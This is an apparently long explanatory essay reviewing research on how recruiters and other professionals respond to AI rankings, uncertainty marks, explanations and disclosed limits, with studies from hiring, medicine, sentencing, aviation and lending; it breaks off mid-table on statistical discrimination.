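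Wilson and colleagues also found that AI advice influenced participants who thought it was poor. For high-status jobs, those who rated the recommendations as poor quality were still 44.6 per cent less likely to favour White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White ones than when they had no advice. An uncertainty display could likewise lower recruiters' opinion of the ranking without changing their shortlists.

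### Overruling a test, or never seeing one

Distrusting an algorithm can also lead to worse hiring decisions. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites 2017 research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li on employers that scored applicants with a job test. Managers who overrode the test hired people who left sooner than those the algorithm would have chosen. This suggests that managers overestimated their ability to improve on the test, although length of stay is only one sign of a good hire and they may have had other qualities in mind.

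As with Ana and Ben, a manager has far more reason to overrule a one-point lead than a ten-point one, but she can't tell how large the lead is if she sees only the candidates' order.

Aka and colleagues ran two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. An AI interviewed applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and wrote a report that rated each skill. In the first experiment, all 1,108 applicants for four kinds of engineering job had completed the interview. Some recruiters shortlisted applicants using their CVs and a score for how well the CV's keywords matched the job, while others also saw the report. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had chosen which candidates then interviewed those on the shortlists.

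Forty-six per cent of the candidates chosen with the report passed the final interview, compared with 29 per cent of those chosen without it. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be from about 1 to 34 points. The second experiment tested the interview in an ordinary hiring process for one junior job and found a difference of 20 points, with a standard error of 11.8. According to the researchers' test, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

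This evidence is more about the effect of information than about reliance, because recruiters in the comparison group never saw the report and so could not reject it. They relied on the CV score, which was too crude to distinguish many of the strong applicants. Their finalists averaged 92, while the best applicants in each job reached only 96.5, so many strong applicants had almost the same score. Recruiters with the report chose people whose CV scores were nearly six points lower on average but who had shown more skill in the interview.

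The result shows the value of finding out what the algorithm doesn't know, at least for junior technical jobs. An interview report would show the recruiter whether Ben can write SQL, while a mark beside his name would show only that the software can't place him. In the second experiment, about 21 per cent of the applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their CV but showed no sign of it. An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96 per cent of the AI's judgements on whether a candidate had shown a skill.

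Most of the extra work fell on applicants, three-quarters of whom did not complete the interview in the second experiment. Recruiters had more applications than they could realistically read in any case. In the group without interviews, reading all 8,957 applications at 31 seconds each would take about 77 hours, to fill a shortlist of 35. In the other group, the platform gave a pass label to 287 of more than 25,000 applicants, and recruiters concentrated on those. Aka and colleagues did not measure how long the recruiters worked, and measured success by a final interview and a later check for new jobs on LinkedIn, so it is unknown whether the people who passed did the job better.

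### Explanations that recruiters liked

A display of uncertainty needs some explanation, and recruiters may misread it. Kalff and Simbeck tested this risk with 410 HR managers in Germany. They recreated the vendor's ranking of applicants described earlier and wrote three kinds of explanation for it:

- "Important features" showed which of a candidate's characteristics had influenced the result.
- "What if?" described what would have to change for the result to be different.
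- "Ranking criteria" listed what the model considers in general.

Every manager first saw the dashboard without an explanation, then with one of the three explanations. After each version, they rated its trustworthiness, transparency and usefulness, among other qualities. They also judged five factual statements, such as "The data foundation is known", by answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell".

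The managers rated their own AI literacy on 15 statements, such as whether they could explain in general terms how machine learning works. Kalff and Simbeck divided them into groups with low (91 people), medium (185) and high (134) literacy.

All three explanations improved the ratings slightly, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The improvement was statistically significant among managers with medium or high literacy, but not among those with low literacy. The results differed for the factual statements.

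| Explanation | AI literacy | Right answers out of 5, before | Right answers out of 5, after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | Low | 2.70 | 2.48 | No |
| Important features | Medium | 2.75 | 2.95 | No |
| Important features | High | 1.98 | 3.35 | Yes, better |
| What if? | Low | 2.93 | 2.36 | Yes, worse |
| What if? | Medium | 2.59 | 2.32 | No |
| What if? | High | 2.29 | 2.55 | No |
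| Ranking criteria | Low | 2.73 | 2.17 | Yes, worse |
| Ranking criteria | Medium | 2.68 | 2.20 | Yes, worse |
| Ranking criteria | High | 2.48 | 2.04 | Yes, worse |

Adding the list of ranking criteria to the dashboard lowered the number of correct answers in every group, though managers with medium or high literacy rated that version better than the plain one. Picking among the three answers at random would give 1.67 correct answers on average, so these managers scored only slightly above chance.

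The only improvement was among the most literate managers who were shown important features. Their starting score of 1.98 was unusually low, and Kalff and Simbeck call it astonishing. A group that does badly by chance will tend to do better the second time whatever it sees, so part of the gain of 1.37 is probably due to chance. The other two highly literate groups started at 2.29 and 2.48. Measured from the average of those two scores, the gain would be about one right answer, which is still substantial.

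The fixed order is a problem for all nine comparisons. Managers may have scored lower on the second version because they were tired or bored, or higher because they had practiced. If an explanation changed the right answer to a statement from "you can't tell" to "yes", anyone who repeated their first answer would also have lost a point. A group that saw the plain dashboard twice would have shown how large these effects were. But fatigue alone can't explain why one explanation helped and another hurt, since the order was the same for both.

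Managers who rated their AI literacy as high did worse with the plain dashboard than those who rated it as low. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence. EU employers must already support their staff's AI literacy, and asking staff to rate their own knowledge would be a poor way to find out who needs training.

None of the dashboards showed uncertainty, and the managers did not choose any candidates, but the explanations resemble what a designer might put beside a rank set. The note "His place depends on one line about SQL" identifies the feature that matters and implies that Ben's rank would change without it. Explanations of which features mattered helped some managers, while explanations of what would change the result helped none significantly and confused those with low literacy. A plainer note such as "Ben mentions SQL once" might be safer, though nobody has compared the two.

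A recruiter using an uncertainty display also has to reach something close to the answer "you can't tell", because the screen doesn't settle whether Ana is better than Ben. If a general list of criteria makes managers worse at judging what a screen does and doesn't establish, adding probabilities to a ranking could do the same.

### The skill to check

Sending doubtful cases to recruiters makes sense only as long as they can judge them. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who used generative AI at work. The interviews took place between September and December 2025. They describe signs of *deskilling*, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise, which were strongest among junior recruiters.

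One participant would not read CVs by hand, comparing it to reading a book. A recruiter with a year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she did not want to end up unable to do her job without it. Another let AI write her interview questions about technologies she didn't understand and said she was "just reading from a prompter". A director of recruitment said his team had used an AI-written scoring guide without noticing an item that did not belong in it, which led to inappropriate rankings of candidates.

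Some participants also seemed to learn from ChatGPT. One had taught herself spreadsheet formulas with its help, and another asked it to explain technical job descriptions in plain language. Surati and colleagues can't show whether recruiters' judgement has declined overall, because they relied on what 22 people remembered and chose to tell them. Repeatedly testing the same recruiters with and without their tools over several years would provide better evidence.

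Most participants said that they made the decisions themselves, but some of them also described handing over large parts of the work. One recruiter said that she could "almost blindly" pass on the 15 per cent of candidates whom an AI agent had approved, and that she still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. Others let AI draft job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides. A display of rank uncertainty would not reveal a mistake in these drafts. For example, if AI added an unnecessary requirement for healthcare experience, a candidate without it could be ranked low with very little uncertainty.

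Several recruiters in the interviews had stopped trusting polished CVs, since applicants use AI to match the job description, and had returned to gut instinct and "vibe checks". If the software marks Ben as uncertain, a recruiter who no longer believes what his CV says about SQL may decide based on her impression of him, which could be less reliable than the score.

In the earlier example of 40 unsure pairs, the marks helped the recruiter only if she judged those pairs better than the software did. If she lost that advantage through years of accepting AI summaries, an accurate display would start to make her decisions worse, even if the software stayed the same.

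### From general warnings to marks on candidates

A statement about a tool's overall accuracy affects every CV equally. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 11.5 seconds longer on each CV than those with the better tool. On a shortlist of 50, that adds up to more than nine minutes, spread across clear cases and close ones. If recruiters spent that time only on ten candidates marked as uncertain, they would have almost a minute more for each, which may be enough to find a detail such as a line about SQL.

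The larger gain might come from the candidates without marks. Suppose that a tool is right on 85 of 100 candidates, as the better tool was, and that a display marks 20 of them as uncertain. Suppose also that the tool is right on 75 of the 80 unmarked candidates and 10 of the 20 marked ones. A recruiter who follows the tool on the unmarked candidates and guesses on the marked ones would make about 85 right decisions. The recruiters in the experiment made about 74, mainly because they overruled correct advice. If the marks persuaded them to follow the tool on the unmarked candidates, they would do far better even if they only guessed on the marked ones.

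The recruiters overruled a nearly infallible tool 15 per cent of the time, which suggests that such persuasion would not be easy. Persuading them could also do harm when a low score is stable but wrong, as the former nurse's might be.

These experiments don't show what effect the marks themselves have. Dell'Acqua's recruiters judged one applicant at a time on a single ability, Wilson and colleagues' participants chose three people from five, and Kalff and Simbeck's managers only answered questions about a ranked list. A recruiter working down a list of 50 has to judge applicants, choose among them and interpret the ranking all at once, and also decide when to stop. Dell'Acqua's method could be adapted to study this. If every recruiter had the same tool and the same description of it, but only half of them saw which candidates were close calls, any difference in time spent or in the number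 of correct decisions would come from the marks. A few factual questions like Kalff and Simbeck's would show whether the recruiters understood the marks.

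## What does disclosure of limits do in other high-stakes decisions?

In an experiment much like this one, all the pilots used the same tool, but only half saw its current confidence level. Doctors, judges and loan officers also receive advice from software, and researchers and courts have tried several ways of warning them about its limits. None of the experiments below tested recruiters, who seldom find out whether their decisions were right.

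### Four kinds of disclosure

A disclosure can be a general warning, an error rate, a description of where the tool fails or a signal about the case at hand. In the invented example below, a tool judges 85 of 100 candidates correctly. A recruiter working alone has an accuracy of about 70 per cent, whichever candidates she judges.

| Kind of disclosure | What the recruiter reads | Her best response | Right decisions |
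|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | "This ranking may contain mistakes" | Unclear | 85 if she follows the ranking, 70 if she ignores it |
| Error rate | "The ranking is wrong about 15 candidates in 100" | Follow it every time | 85 |
| Where the tool fails | "The ranking is unreliable for career changers" | Judge the 10 career changers herself | 88 |
| Signal about the case | "The software can't place Ben reliably" | Judge the 20 marked candidates herself | 89 |

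(The tool is right about 4 of the 10 career changers and 10 of the 20 marked candidates.)

As with the unsure pairs earlier, knowing when to overrule the tool helps the recruiter only because her judgments of candidates with uncertain rankings are more accurate than the tool's rankings. The results in the table also depend on her reading the disclosure and responding sensibly, and people often don't.

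### Warnings for doctors and judges

Doctors' training often includes general warnings about AI. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors trained to use AI could consult a language model's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors for some of the doctors. The wrong advice still misled those doctors, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Because all the doctors had been trained, the trial can't show whether training made them more careful, only that it did not fully protect them. The AI literacy training that European employers must now support may have the same weakness.

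In Wisconsin, judges receive their warning in writing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting and received six years in prison. The court's background report on him included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk that an offender will commit further crimes. Loomis argued that the scores had violated his right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but only if the report warns them that:

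- the developer treats the method as a trade secret and doesn't disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk;
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

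The court added that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

None of these cautions includes an error rate. The third comes closest to describing where the tool fails, but a judge could not learn from it whether a particular Black defendant's score is too high, or by how much. She could take all four seriously and still not know what to do differently. A recruiter would have the same problem with a notice that hiring software "may undervalue career changers."

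No published study seems to compare sentences passed with and without the cautions. The report on Loomis already included a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The sentencing judge still cited the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. Those other reasons might have been enough, so the case doesn't show that the scores changed the sentence.

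The opinion also quotes an estimate from Wisconsin's corrections department that is similar to an error rate. The department expected staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tool doesn't take into account, and wanted them to feel free to override it. A recruiter given the same guidance would expect about five exceptions on a shortlist of 50, but might override the software for the wrong five candidates.

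### Explaining where a tool fails

Explaining a tool's weaknesses can make people trust it more. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with an automated aid giving its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable versions. Those who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when the aid did not deserve that trust.

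The explanation therefore changed decisions without reliably calibrating trust. It may have made the errors seem understandable and less alarming, but a student who knows why an aid makes mistakes still has to recognise the slides it gets wrong. A vendor who explained that its parser can misread unusual job titles might similarly reassure recruiters about a poor product. An explanation might also have a different effect in hiring, because the students had lost trust after seeing mistakes, whereas a recruiter seldom discovers that the software ranked a good candidate too low and so may never have lost trust in it.

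Few studies seem to have tested telling clinicians in advance where a particular model fails. In the closest recent experiment, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 members of the British public assessed an AI that classifies skin lesions. Five groups received different introductions to the AI. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. This limit closely resembles one in CV scoring, where rewriting a CV without altering the facts can change its score.

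Everyone then saw 15 cases, each with the AI's prediction, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that mattered most. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with several measures of the AI's real performance. Disclosing the limit had an inconsistent effect on ratings of individual cases, compared with the group that received the least information, and no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole. Trust calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either.

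Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions they had read beforehand. The set of cases accounted for 30.6 per cent of the variation in how well case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, on average, and the introductions for only another 3.2 per cent. But part of that difference would arise even if people noticed nothing about the cases. If two people both give the AI a trust rating of 70, and it is right on 70 per cent of one person's cases and 50 per cent of the other's, the first looks perfectly calibrated and the second is 20 points out. The set of cases explained just 6.4 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

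The experiment measured ratings rather than medical decisions, and professionals might use the same information better. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that when an AI gave wrong advice on skin diseases, non-experts deferred to it but clinicians caught its errors. Recruiters are professionals too, but skill at judging a CV is much harder to verify than skill at diagnosing a rash.

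### Signals about the case at hand

The strongest evidence for a signal that changes from case to case comes from aviation. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a study of 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 also saw continually updated information about its confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches.

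Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The comparison group already knew the aid's error rate, so the improvement came from the updates. For hiring, this favours showing uncertainty beside a candidate's name over giving an accuracy figure in a manual.

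However, when a pilot responds wrongly to ice, the aircraft's behaviour quickly gives her a reason to try something else, whereas a recruiter who wrongly rejects Ben gets no such feedback. The confidence signal may have worked partly because it made pilots readier to notice and act on the aircraft's feedback, and we can't tell from the experiment how useful the signal would be without that feedback.

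Other signals about a case have been less effective. In a University of Michigan study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from descriptions and chest X-rays, according to Michigan Engineering. An AI rated how likely each of three diseases was, and half the clinicians also saw an explanation of its ratings. In some cases, the researchers used deliberately biased models. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes one that tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients and highlighted body fat on the X-ray as its explanation.

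| What the clinicians saw | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Normal AI | 75.9% |
| Normal AI with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased AI had lowered accuracy by 11 points, and the explanation recovered about two of them, which was not statistically significant. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7 per cent of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone who doesn't expect that kind of mistake may see highlighted body fat as a detail of the image instead of a warning. This is one argument for combining general training with signals about individual cases. Training would teach a recruiter what kinds of mistake to expect, and a note such as "Ben mentions SQL once" would show her where to look for one.

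References to evidence are another kind of signal, because the reader can check whether they support the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 doctors rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent when they had a language model that gave citations with its answers. Doctors switched to the model's answer 64.3 per cent of the time when they had been wrong and it was right. When the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer 64.6 per cent of the time, which means they gave up more than a third of those right answers. The study measured the combined effect of the model and its citations, so it doesn't show how much the citations contributed.

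A less detailed signal can be more useful. Hoong describes a randomised experiment in which loan specialists assessed applications with a continuous AI risk score, a coarser version of that score, or no AI. The coarser version used a cut-off derived from a mathematical model of the decision. Specialists who saw it made significantly better decisions than either of the other groups. A simple label such as "close to the cut-off" might likewise help a recruiter more than a complete rank set. But researchers can use loan outcomes to check which signal works best, and an employer choosing its own cut-offs would have much less evidence.

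### Feedback and right answers

The table compares the conditions in which people make these decisions.

| Decision | Time available | Feedback | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot responding to ice | Very short | The aircraft responds at once | Known in the simulator |
| Student looking for a soldier | One slide at a time | The student sees the aid's mistakes | Known |
| Clinician making a diagnosis | Minutes to days | The patient's progress, which treatment can obscure | Often known later |
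| Judge passing sentence | Usually longer than a single CV gets | Years later, and the sentence affects the outcome | No single right sentence |
| Lender choosing a borrower | Depends on the lender | Months or years later, only for approved loans | Repayment, only for approved loans |
| Recruiter screening a CV | Often under a minute | Months later, only for people hired | No agreed standard |

Lending resembles hiring most in its feedback, because a lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Sentencing is similar, since a judge can't observe what a prisoner would have done on probation. The pilots share the recruiter's time pressure, but they usually see how their decisions turn out. The clearest success for a signal about individual cases was therefore with pilots, whose setting is one of the least like hiring.

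More feedback would not necessarily solve the problem. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to decide whether to give patients a fictitious treatment. An AI had wrongly classified the patients as more or less sensitive to it. In one experiment the treatment worked moderately and equally well for both groups, and in another it did not work for anyone. In both experiments, the doctors trusted the AI's classification and did not use the available information to override it. In the second, they also did not realise that the treatment was useless.

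A recruiter might treat her own results the same way. If she invites mostly high-scoring candidates and some do well, she may credit the ranking even though she has hardly any low-scoring hires to compare them with.

People who notice an AI's mistakes may become warier of it without learning which advice to reject. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants trusted an imperfect AI less after seeing its diagnoses, but they still tended to follow it, sometimes to a wrong answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, also found reports of trust collapsing after errors even though the system was performing within its expected range. A recruiter who learns of one badly misplaced candidate could react as strongly, although one error is little evidence about the other 49 candidates on her shortlist.

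### Choosing not to know why

Details shown on demand help only the people who click on them. The economist Alex Chan tested whether people want explanations of AI advice, in an experiment that Harvard Business School publicised in June 2026 (*When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges*, 2026). In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided whether a private US lender would approve real $10,000 loans.

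*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) is the preregistration of a study planned for 2,500 participants. In the design, each participant considers two unemployed borrowers, one whom an AI has classified as low risk and one it has classified as high risk. Some participants always see an explanation of the AI's assessment, some never see one, and others can choose. Some receive a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others receive $1.00 if the loan is repaid, so that they benefit from repayment as the lender does.

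The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 per cent of participants in a lending study chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than those with a fixed bonus to want the risk scores, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the research. When an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised one borrower's risk score, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat both borrowers equally.

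Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. A participant who doesn't know why the AI flagged a borrower can follow its advice, earn the bonus and avoid feeling responsible for discrimination. In support of this interpretation, the difference between the bonus groups shrank when the researchers hid the borrowers' demographics or described the explanation as purely financial. (The November 2025 abstract says that the effect "disappeared" and the 2026 one that it "faded", so some difference may have remained.)

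Moral discomfort explains only part of the result, because many participants with a fixed bonus also did not open the explanation. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* suggests that people may not expect to understand an explanation of AI advice, or that the explanations may be poor. Reading also takes effort, and these participants were online workers who stood to earn a bonus of at most a dollar.

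If recruiters opened explanations as often as Chan's participants, they would read four or five of the ten attached to the uncertain candidates on a shortlist. A recruiter whose employer rewards her for filling jobs quickly might open fewer, especially if she suspected she would find an explanation like "This score is low because of a two-year career break". Part of the time saving calculated earlier for details on demand would then come from recruiters not reading explanations they needed. A safer design would always show the mark and a short reason, and put only the technical detail behind a click.

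People also avoid explanations because they underestimate how useful they are. In Chan's second experiment, an AI labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned privately that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the label if they knew it depended on the gap. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose by 23.7 per cent among those given guidance on how the two pieces of information fitted together.

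Suppose a recruiter has just learned from Ben that he has used SQL every day for six years. She may see no need to open the explanation of why the software is unsure of him. But if it shows that he ranks low because he mentioned SQL only once, she has good reason to overrule the ranking. Recruiters might need an example like this in their training before they start opening explanations at the right times.

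Showing everyone the explanation risks making recruiters rely less on what they already know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment with 752 people who had information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's reasoning made them trust it more but use their own information less. An explanation beside Ben's name should therefore prompt the recruiter to add what she knows, perhaps with a question such as "Do you have other evidence of his SQL?" Nobody has tested whether that wording would be enough.

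### When most candidates have a warning

*Habituation* means responding less to something because it keeps happening. Recruiters are likely to habituate to a general warning at the top of every ranking, since its wording never changes. They can also habituate to marks on individual candidates if there are too many of them.

Suppose a tool is wrong about 15 of 100 candidates. A cautious display marks 80 candidates, including 14 of the mistakes. A more selective display marks 20, and half of those are mistakes. The cautious display misses fewer mistakes, but the tool was right in 66 of the 80 marked cases, so a recruiter who checks them all will usually find nothing to change. If she gets tired and checks only every second mark, she will catch about seven mistakes, fewer than the ten she would catch by checking every mark on the selective display.

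The review of healthcare studies found signs of low trust, including clinicians dismissing alerts. Dismissal alone doesn't prove habituation, because some alerts should be dismissed. To tell habituation from justified dismissal, researchers would need to follow the same people long enough to see whether they started ignoring useful warnings too. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots flew 28 approaches each, and Ventura and colleagues' participants saw 15 cases. A recruiter who saw ten uncertainty marks on each shortlist would have seen more than 28 by her third vacancy.

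One response is to warn people only when they seem to need it. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, note that most research has focused on keeping information on display, and less on detecting when someone's trust has become miscalibrated. They propose detecting this from people's behaviour. Hiring software might, for instance, show a warning only after a recruiter had passed over several marked candidates without opening their CVs. This behaviour would not prove that she was wrong, however, because she might already know those candidates.

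### Who takes the blame?

A disclosure can transfer responsibility to the user without improving the decision. Wisconsin's cautions help make the use of COMPAS scores at sentencing lawful, but they leave the judge to decide how much weight to give the scores. A vendor could achieve something similar with a line such as "Scores are estimates, and the recruiter remains responsible for all decisions". If a candidate later complained, the vendor could point to the warning, even though it had not helped the recruiter assess that candidate.

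Recruiters already have to answer for software they don't fully understand. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) draws on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Employers expected staff to communicate and defend AI decisions, and staff rarely passed on the AI's output unchanged. A manager who asks why a candidate is on the shortlist may therefore hear the recruiter's version of the software's output, possibly without its uncertainty.

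Employers may also discourage people from acting on a warning. In a controlled experiment reported in TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, managers paid lower bonuses to people who departed from an AI's advice, even when those people had put in more effort and made better decisions. A recruiter who expects this treatment has reason to choose the higher-ranked of two candidates even when both are equally likely to fail in the job, because she could be penalized for overruling the ranking if the other candidate failed. A mark showing that the software could not separate the two might protect her, but only if her manager sees it too.

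The way an employer describes an AI may affect who feels responsible. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the AI was labelled an "employee", managers found 18 per cent fewer errors. The share of responsibility they assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points, and the share they assigned to the AI rose by 8. But *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, covers what appears to be the same or a closely related experiment and reports that most differences between groups were not statistically significant. The large difference was among managers whose organisations already had AI employees, so the label may matter mainly in such firms.

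Asking people to give reasons might make their responsibility more than a formality. Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, agreed with the court's cautions but would also have required judges who consider a risk tool to explain their reasoning meaningfully on the record. A recruiter could write a sentence about each marked candidate, saying what she checked and why she accepted or rejected the software's ranking. At a minute each, notes on ten candidates would take ten minutes. They would let a colleague see whether she had read Ben's CV or just repeated the software's summary, though a recruiter in a hurry could ask a chatbot to write them.

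## Do candidates marked as uncertain get a fairer look?

Notes on marked candidates could also show whether recruiters treat those candidates fairly. The software is usually least certain about people with unusual careers and people from groups that are rare in the employer's past data, because it has the least evidence about them. A recruiter who sees the mark might reread the candidate's CV, or might take the mark as a reason to choose someone who looks safer.

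### Who is hard to score?

A model may lack data on people such as the former nurse. Rastogi and Joachims point out in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) that it may also lack information for reasons unrelated to an applicant's ability. For example, some American schools don't offer Advanced Placement classes, so their pupils apply to college without the grades that help a model identify strong applicants.

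In their main example, 12,000 people apply for 500 college places. The model has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants. It gives 1,000 of them a 90 per cent chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1 per cent chance. It can't tell the 2,000 minority applicants apart, so it gives each of them a 10 per cent chance. All these probabilities may be accurate, and they imply that about 200 minority applicants are qualified. But staff who read from the top of the ranking will fill every place before they open any minority applications.

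Recruiters' own judgments can add uncertainty. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) suggests that people judge candidates less precisely when they have little experience of the candidates' group. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) models employers who combine an objective signal with a subjective impression, which is noisier for minority applicants. In this model, the extra noise grows with the square of the weight on the impression, so doubling the weight quadruples that noise if nothing else changes. Gut instinct may therefore be a poor way to resolve uncertainty in the software's rankings.

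### A bonus for unfamiliar candidates

Ordinary hiring models learn from people the firm has already interviewed and keep recommending similar people, so the firm never finds out about other kinds of candidates. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman treat hiring as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to try unfamiliar ones sometimes, even if a familiar one looks better now.

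Their algorithm ranks applicants by

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × distinctiveness

*Distinctiveness* is √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*)), where *x* lists the applicant's characteristics, *x̄* lists the average applicant's and *V* measures how much past applicants varied. A difference from the average counts for more on a characteristic that hardly varies in the data. *V* also grows as data accumulate, so four times as much data of the same kind would halve the bonus. The total is roughly the upper end of a 95 per cent range for the applicant's true chance.

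Suppose the model predicts 0.50 for the former nurse and 0.60 for a statistics graduate. After weighting, her bonus is 0.15 and the graduate's is 0.02, so she scores 0.65 to the graduate's 0.62 and gets the interview. The firm accepts a lower chance of a hire this time in return for learning about people like her. If career changers do well, the next one might have a prediction of 0.58 and a bonus of 0.05, and still rank ahead of the graduate. If they do badly, the figures might be 0.45 and 0.05, and the graduate would rank ahead.

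Unlike masking, this bonus would pick out the former nurse, because it depends on how unusual her background is rather than how much her score changes.

Li, Raymond and Bergman tested the idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. They trained the models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used them to choose whom to interview among people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants.

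| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Share the firm hired or would have hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The demographic figures come directly from the records. The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li, Raymond and Bergman inferred those people's chances of being hired from similar applicants it did interview. Outcomes among interviewees are consistent with these estimates. When the bonus model and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed about which interviewees belonged in the top half, the company had hired 17 per cent of the bonus model's choices and 6 per cent of the other model's.

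A further check, on borderline applicants who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient screener, is less convincing. The firm hired 8.5 per cent of those with high scores from the bonus model and 6.3 per cent of those with low scores, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. All of these figures measure whether the firm wanted the person and the person accepted, not how well the person did the job.

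The bonus favours applicants whose characteristics are rare in the data, whether or not they are disadvantaged. Asian applicants made up 57 per cent of the people recruiters chose to interview but 43 per cent of those the bonus model chose, partly because they were so common in the data. When the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Asian share rose to 63 per cent and the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24 to 14 per cent. An employer that can't legally use those characteristics would therefore see a smaller gain in diversity.

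Nobody in this study saw a bonus or an uncertainty mark. The results support interviewing more people whom the software can't judge well, but they don't show that recruiters would choose those people if the screen marked them as uncertain.

### Reasons to pass them over

People often avoid options whose odds they don't know. Many would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even though they have no reason to expect fewer red balls in the second. Earlier research had found that people also mark down options when information is missing. In *Missing Information in Selection*, Highhouse and Hause (1995) applied the same idea to choosing employees, and they argue that people who do this are avoiding ambiguity. A label that draws attention to the gap in Ben's CV could lead recruiters to mark him down further.

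Economists have shown that even an unprejudiced employer may pass over people whose ability is hard to measure. In the model of Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, the employer's best estimate of an applicant's ability is

(1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

where γ is the test's reliability for that group, from 0 to 1. The less reliable the test, the closer the estimate stays to the average. An employer who dislikes risk also subtracts a discount, *k* × the variance in ability that remains once the score is known.

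Suppose ability has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 in each of two groups. The test's typical error is 5 points for the first group and 10 for the second, so its reliability is 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Let *k* be 0.1.

| | Test error of 5 points | Test error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ability of someone who scores 80 | 76 | 70 |
| The same estimate after the risk discount | 74 | 65 |
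| Share whose true ability is above 75 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
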